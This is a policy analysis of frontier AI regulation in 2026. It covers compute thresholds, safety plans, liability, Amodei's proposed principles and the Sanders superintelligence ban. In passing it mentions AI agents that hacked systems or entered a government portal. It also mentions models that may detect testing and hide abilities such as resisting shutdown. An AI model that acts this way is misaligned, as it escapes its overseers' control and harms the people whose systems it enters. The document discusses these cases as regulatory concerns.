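The lawsuit is the clearest case of an incident causing a government to act. An attorney general can sue over an attack only after it has happened. Similarly, an Australian minister asked for the Medicare statistics to be moved to a safer platform because an agent had entered the portal. Unlike general warnings, incidents also give officials specific records to demand.

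The timing in Congress is harder to interpret. Coxon resigned 49 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Hawley's letter, the closed Senate briefing and the "Rogue AI" hearing followed within about three weeks. Perhaps the attack had little political effect until an insider said publicly what he thought it meant. But Congress is usually in recess in August, and the outside investigators published their findings only at the end of that month, so Congress might have been just as active in September without him.

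Johnson is a useful comparison because he opposed heavy regulation both before and after the attack. In September, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) quoted his fear that "China will overlap us". But by then he had proposed bringing leading AI executives to Congress to discuss regulation. The attack and the warnings together seem to have changed his agenda more than his policy. One politician does not represent a whole government, but as Speaker he had considerable power over which bills the House considered.

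The content of the responses is better evidence of what influenced them than their timing is. Coxon and Amodei warned mainly about companies racing to build systems that improve themselves. The bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced would punish developers whose agents hack, and California's lawsuit also concerns hacking. Both match the Hugging Face incident much more closely than those warnings. Congress has not adopted Amodei's speed limit, the measure closest to the warnings. This suggests that incidents influenced what some officials wanted to punish more than warnings influenced what they wanted to prevent.

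However, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all came before the attack and rested largely on forecasts and expert advice about harm that had not yet occurred. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comparable law in response to the incidents. This is weak evidence that warnings prompt legislation better than incidents do, because little more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and California took a year after the veto of SB 1047 to enact SB 53.

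Incidents and warnings are also hard to separate because both become more common as models grow more capable. The attack made later warnings more believable, and earlier warnings helped people see the attack as more than an ordinary security failure. The Business Times says that Democratic midterm victories and public concern about security and the economy have also made safety legislation more likely. Fear of losing jobs to AI could therefore help pass a law about rogue agents.

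Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI, but he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. If Congress does pass a law, researchers can compare it with the testing bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, ten months before the attack. Any provisions that appear in both predate the incidents of 2026, although they may have passed because of those incidents.

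## How missing information shapes the form of the rules

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI models have to decide which models or companies the law covers and what those companies must do. Officials cannot measure danger directly, so legislators have to base the law on something else. They can use a measurable sign of danger, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. They can also regulate the company as a whole, make it write its own safety plan, require it to prove that a model is safe, or make it pay for any harm. Officials need different information to enforce each approach.

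### Computing and revenue as signs of danger

Most laws on frontier models rely on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's strictest duties apply above 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than US$500 million in revenue. None of these figures marks a point at which models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research has found models above 10²⁶ to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, mostly meant the same compute threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

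Compute has practical advantages. Developers know in advance how much they will use, and officials can roughly check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

But a small model can be very capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Models of this kind do better on many tasks when they get more time to think, but training compute does not reflect that extra time.

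Any fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷ calculations. At that rate, a developer could match them with 10²⁶ after about 27 months and with 10²⁵ after about 53, and so fall below the thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, more companies would also cross the thresholds with models that nobody worries about.

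Legislators also have to decide which calculations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include computing used to generate artificial training data, runs that fail and restart, and learning that continues after a model's release. If two states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the counting method that kept them under it, and inspectors would end up auditing arithmetic that has little to do with safety.

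Revenue is easier to check, because accountants already audit it, and it spares small companies. But it measures commercial success. A developer that used its best model only for its own research might earn nothing from it, and a new company could raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before selling anything. SB 53's fullest duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, so a developer that falls short of either is exempt from them. A law that covered developers exceeding either threshold would miss fewer dangerous developers but burden more harmless ones.

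A law can let officials update its threshold. The testing bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but allows the responsible secretary to propose a new definition. The European Commission can already apply the EU's strictest duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if it judges the model powerful enough. To use such powers well, officials need to know which powerful models fall below the current threshold, including unreleased ones.

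### Rules for the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to particular models. The law might cover a company, for example, once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. Officials could identify these companies from their financial accounts without knowing the name or size of any model.

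This approach would cover models that are still in training and models that never leave the company. It would also cover risks that are not properties of a model, such as poor protection of secret training methods or an employee who sabotages a safety system. A covered company could not escape the rules by keeping each model just below a threshold.

Spending is still only an indirect sign of danger. A small group that stole a leading model's weights would have spent almost nothing on research. A large company could spread its spending across subsidiaries or label some of it as something other than AI, so the law would have to add up the spending of related companies and define AI research carefully. For now, these problems are smaller than the problems with using compute as the measure, because all frontier developers in the United States spend enormous amounts.

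Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what the covered companies should have to do. They think the main task of regulation at present, or at least one of the main tasks, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A company-based law could therefore begin with disclosure and add stricter duties later without redefining which companies it covers.

### Safety plans that companies write themselves

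Regulators usually tell companies either what to do or what to achieve. A rule that every saw must have a guard works when companies are similar and officials know which precautions are effective. A limit on the pollution from a chimney works when officials can measure the result. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined a third approach for cases where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, in which regulators require each company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it.

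American food safety law uses this method. A meat processor has to identify the points at which bacteria could contaminate its products, set controls there and keep records. Inspectors can review the plan and the records without testing every product. Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in US states that required them to plan how to reduce pollution reported larger falls in toxic releases than comparable factories elsewhere, although the factories supplied the figures themselves.

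SB 53 is largely a law of this type, and the approach suits frontier AI because the developer knows its models better than any official could. Officials then need to know whether the plan is good and whether the company follows it. Compliance is easier to check, particularly if the plan contains dates and numbers.

Officials can judge the quality of a safety plan by looking at how it changes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes AI companies' early safety commitments as often vague and thinly justified. He compares them to the first version of a product, released to find its faults. He suggests that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour than to how often companies revise their commitments, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Officials can check these things without being able to judge the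 science. But a company can also revise a plan to weaken it, so officials would need the old versions and the reasons for each change.

A company may also keep one plan for the regulator and another for itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that it will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since lawyers write binding promises more cautiously than engineers write working procedures. An inspector should still ask staff which document they use.

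### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how reliance on a company's knowledge can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf, largely because it lacks the staff. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another US$1.8 billion.

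Boeing's 737 MAX had a new program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 found that important facts had not reached the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the agency did not. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not fully understand the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the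 pilots' manuals. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

The FAA had legal powers, an established procedure and decades of experience, but it still failed, partly because it was working from an outdated description of MCAS. An AI regulator would start with much less, and its information would become outdated much sooner because developers adjust their models far more often than Boeing adjusts an aircraft.

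After the crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say in which individual employees could act on its behalf. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any change that makes an earlier assessment wrong, and let the employees who check models for the government report to it directly, with protection against dismissal.

Delegation can work, and the FAA certified many very safe airliners through a similar arrangement. But the FAA could learn from each accident and ground a faulty aircraft, while an AI regulator might not be able to correct its mistakes after a catastrophe.

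### Making the developer prove safety

When nobody is sure whether a product is dangerous, the outcome depends on whether regulators must prove it is dangerous or the company must prove it is safe. A 1976 US law on toxic substances generally required the Environmental Protection Agency to have some evidence of risk before it could order a company to test a chemical already on sale. The agency therefore needed evidence to get evidence, a problem that people who sue AI companies also face. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when it began its reviews in 1979. Drug companies, by contrast, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until they have shown that it is safe and effective.

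This choice matters a great deal in the earlier example, where a rule costs 10 and a dangerous model does harm worth 100, so the rule is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. If officials could act only after proving that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, they would have to leave alone a model with a 20 per cent chance of danger, although its expected harm is twice the cost of the rule. If developers instead had to prove that the chance was below 1 per cent, the law would restrict a model with a 5 per cent chance, although its expected harm is half the cost of the rule.

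The burden of proof also affects what developers disclose. A developer benefits from having no bad results on file when officials must prove danger, but if it must prove safety itself, it loses by staying silent and so has a reason to run tests. It might still run ten tests and submit only the best three, so the law would have to require it to list each test before running it.

The EU's AI Act uses a mild version of this approach, because the developer of a model above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception. A draft bill that circulated in October 2026 instead put the burden of proof on the government. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted the draft, under which the government could block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Officials would rarely have had the evidence to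 show this in time.

Sometimes nobody can prove that a model is safe, as with the 2025 models that might have helped novices make biological weapons. A drug trial measures a defined effect in a sample of patients, but nothing similar exists for a model that millions of people use in different ways and that may detect when it is being tested. A law that demanded proof could amount to a ban, while the requirement could become a formality if a plausible argument were enough. Legislators would therefore have to define what evidence is good enough, which is difficult but easier than judging each model's danger.

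### Making the developer pay

Liability requires the least knowledge from officials before harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than the government about their own risks. A company that expects to pay for harm will use that knowledge to prevent it, even if officials don't know about the danger.

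Shavell also explained when this fails. Suppose a safety measure costs US$50 million and cuts the chance of a US$1 trillion disaster from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent. That is worth US$100 million to society. A developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would buy the measure. But if the developer is worth US$200 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so the measure is worth only US$20 million to its owners, who therefore have a financial reason to refuse it. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, the ones that worry frontier AI regulators most. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer would want to inspect the developer, but no insurer could cover US$1 trillion.

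The type of liability affects what a court has to find out. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence for that is in the developer's files. Under the strict liability that Paul Ohm proposed to the Senate, the victim need only show that the system caused the harm, though even that could be hard if a criminal had combined a model's advice with information from elsewhere. Under a negligence rule, managers may also prefer that nobody write down a risk, because a written warning can later become evidence against the company.

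### What Amodei's principles would require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) combines most of these approaches in five principles for a law on frontier companies. He considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. The table is based on the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

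| Principle | What the law would require | What a government would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | When training and internal use begin, and whether the assessment matches what staff know |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, with power to block a model | The model that the company actually uses, including unreleased versions |
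| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's | What the evaluators asked for and did not get |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors | How much more capable the model is, when training ended, and what staff use it for |
| Limits tied to safety | No training or deployment above certain levels of capability without matching safety | Both capability and safety, on scales that do not yet exist |

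Risk assessments would depend on the start of a training run, which outsiders cannot see. A government could require notice of every large run and check the notices against data centres' electricity use and chip records. It would be harder to tell whether an assessment was honest. Mowshowitz supports requiring assessments but does not know how anyone could write the requirement to make it hard for a determined company to game.

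Compulsory tests have a similar weakness, because a company could submit one version of a model and use another. An agency could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and developers change weights often, so the agency would have to decide which changes need a new test.

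The third principle is the easiest to enforce, since embedded evaluators will notice when they are denied access and can tell the government. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the evaluators could be officials or government-licensed private organisations. If they were private, the government would have to know which were competent and independent. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could pick the most lenient.

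### Enforcing the waiting period

The government would have to know when the waiting period starts, though counting the days after that is easy. Developers often keep training a model after the main run, and a company could use an unfinished version in its research before declaring training complete. The proposal also exempts safety work, but an engineer who used the new model to find errors in training code might be making the next model safer, more capable or both. To tell which, an inspector would need logs showing who used the model and for what, and someone able to understand them.

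How much the wait would slow a company depends on how often it produces a stronger model. If it did so every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each new model out of capability research for half to three quarters of that time, while the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself would do so for about 12 per cent. The company could still use older models for that research during the wait. This supports a criticism by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

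To set the right length for a waiting period, a government would need to know how much AI now speeds up AI research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. But Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. The agency responsible would need that evidence, at least in confidence.

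### Tying capability to safety

Amodei's fifth principle would require the most of a government. An agency would set levels of capability, decide how safe a model at each level must be, and block models that fell short. He prefers this to a cap on computing, and the agency could block models even when the danger was not imminent. He does not propose numerical values for these levels or safety requirements. The agency would need to compare progress in capability with progress in safety, and there is no accepted unit for either.

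Perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, is one possible measure of capability. OpenAI has proposed it, and Amodei called it a step towards a common standard. It is easy to calculate and harder to dispute than a general impression of intelligence. However, like training compute, it measures danger only indirectly. Developers can make a model much better at hacking by rewarding it for successful attacks, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

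Safety is even harder to measure. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear, as quoted in Common Dreams, that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any system of official approval, including the charters that supporters of a ban propose. It applies less to embedded evaluators and incident reports, which can be useful even when nobody certifies that a model is safe.

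In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also writes that companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. A developer would then still have a financial reason to deal with a danger that it knew about but an agency had missed.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would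 then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The pause requires less judgement than anything in Amodei's fifth principle, because it depends mainly on the amount of computing used. But a busy data centre may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and officials would need records from inside to tell which. They would also have to decide how to count further training of existing models. A developer could improve a model that had taken 10²⁷ calculations by adding 0.5 per cent more, or 5 × 10²⁴. The extra training is below the threshold if officials count it separately, but the total is far above it if they add the two together.

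The length of the pause would depend on politics. A president who wanted a longer one could leave posts in the department empty, and the Senate could extend it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. Opponents of the pause would have a reason to fill the department quickly, perhaps with people who would write lenient rules.

The ban would be far harder to enforce. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, said "match or exceed", which would have set a lower threshold. Under either wording, the department would have to choose which people to compare with the model. A system that beat the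 average adult in 60 tests out of 100, but the best specialist in only five, would be illegal by the first comparison but not the second.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity, so officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities they can test for, such as resisting shutdown or breaking into computers without permission. A model might not show these abilities if it detects the test. The bill requires the department to monitor frontier systems for such abilities throughout their existence and supervise their removal. The department could also order a system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

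Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors would usually have to show that an executive had known about a serious risk and ignored it, so internal warnings would be central evidence. Under what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", a company could be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Severe penalties can partly make up for a small chance of being caught, but they also give everyone involved more reason to hide what happened.

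AI company employees who support the bill include a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The case against new federal rules

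Opponents of both plans doubt that the federal government could run them well. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* points to losses at the Postal Service and the passenger railway Amtrak, but concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its warning about political interference is stronger. A department that decides which AI systems may go ahead could favour companies friendly to the president, or press developers to change how their models answer political questions. Much of the evidence behind its decisions would be confidential, so the public would know less than the government, as the government now knows less than the companies. A court or independent inspector with access to the files could reduce the risk of interference.

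Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, makes a related criticism in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Those officials might become too cautious, because a harmful model they approved would make the news, while the public might never learn what it had lost if they wrongly blocked a model. They might also become too lenient if they depended on AI companies for expertise.

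Another objection is that an American law would bind only American developers. Hot Air says that a Chinese model released in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that Chinese models with public weights can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to run. If American rules delayed domestic models or made them more expensive, some customers would switch to models whose developers American officials could not inspect. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills Amodei supports that would tighten export controls: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. These bills might slow future Chinese models, but they could not recall weights people have already downloaded.

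Not knowing which rules work is also a reason to let states experiment. If California relied on safety plans, New York on a register and a third state on strict liability, researchers could compare the results, which a single national rule would not allow. But developers sell the same models everywhere, so they may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and one state's mistake could harm people in all the others. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. States could then test stricter rules, but not whether weaker ones would be enough.
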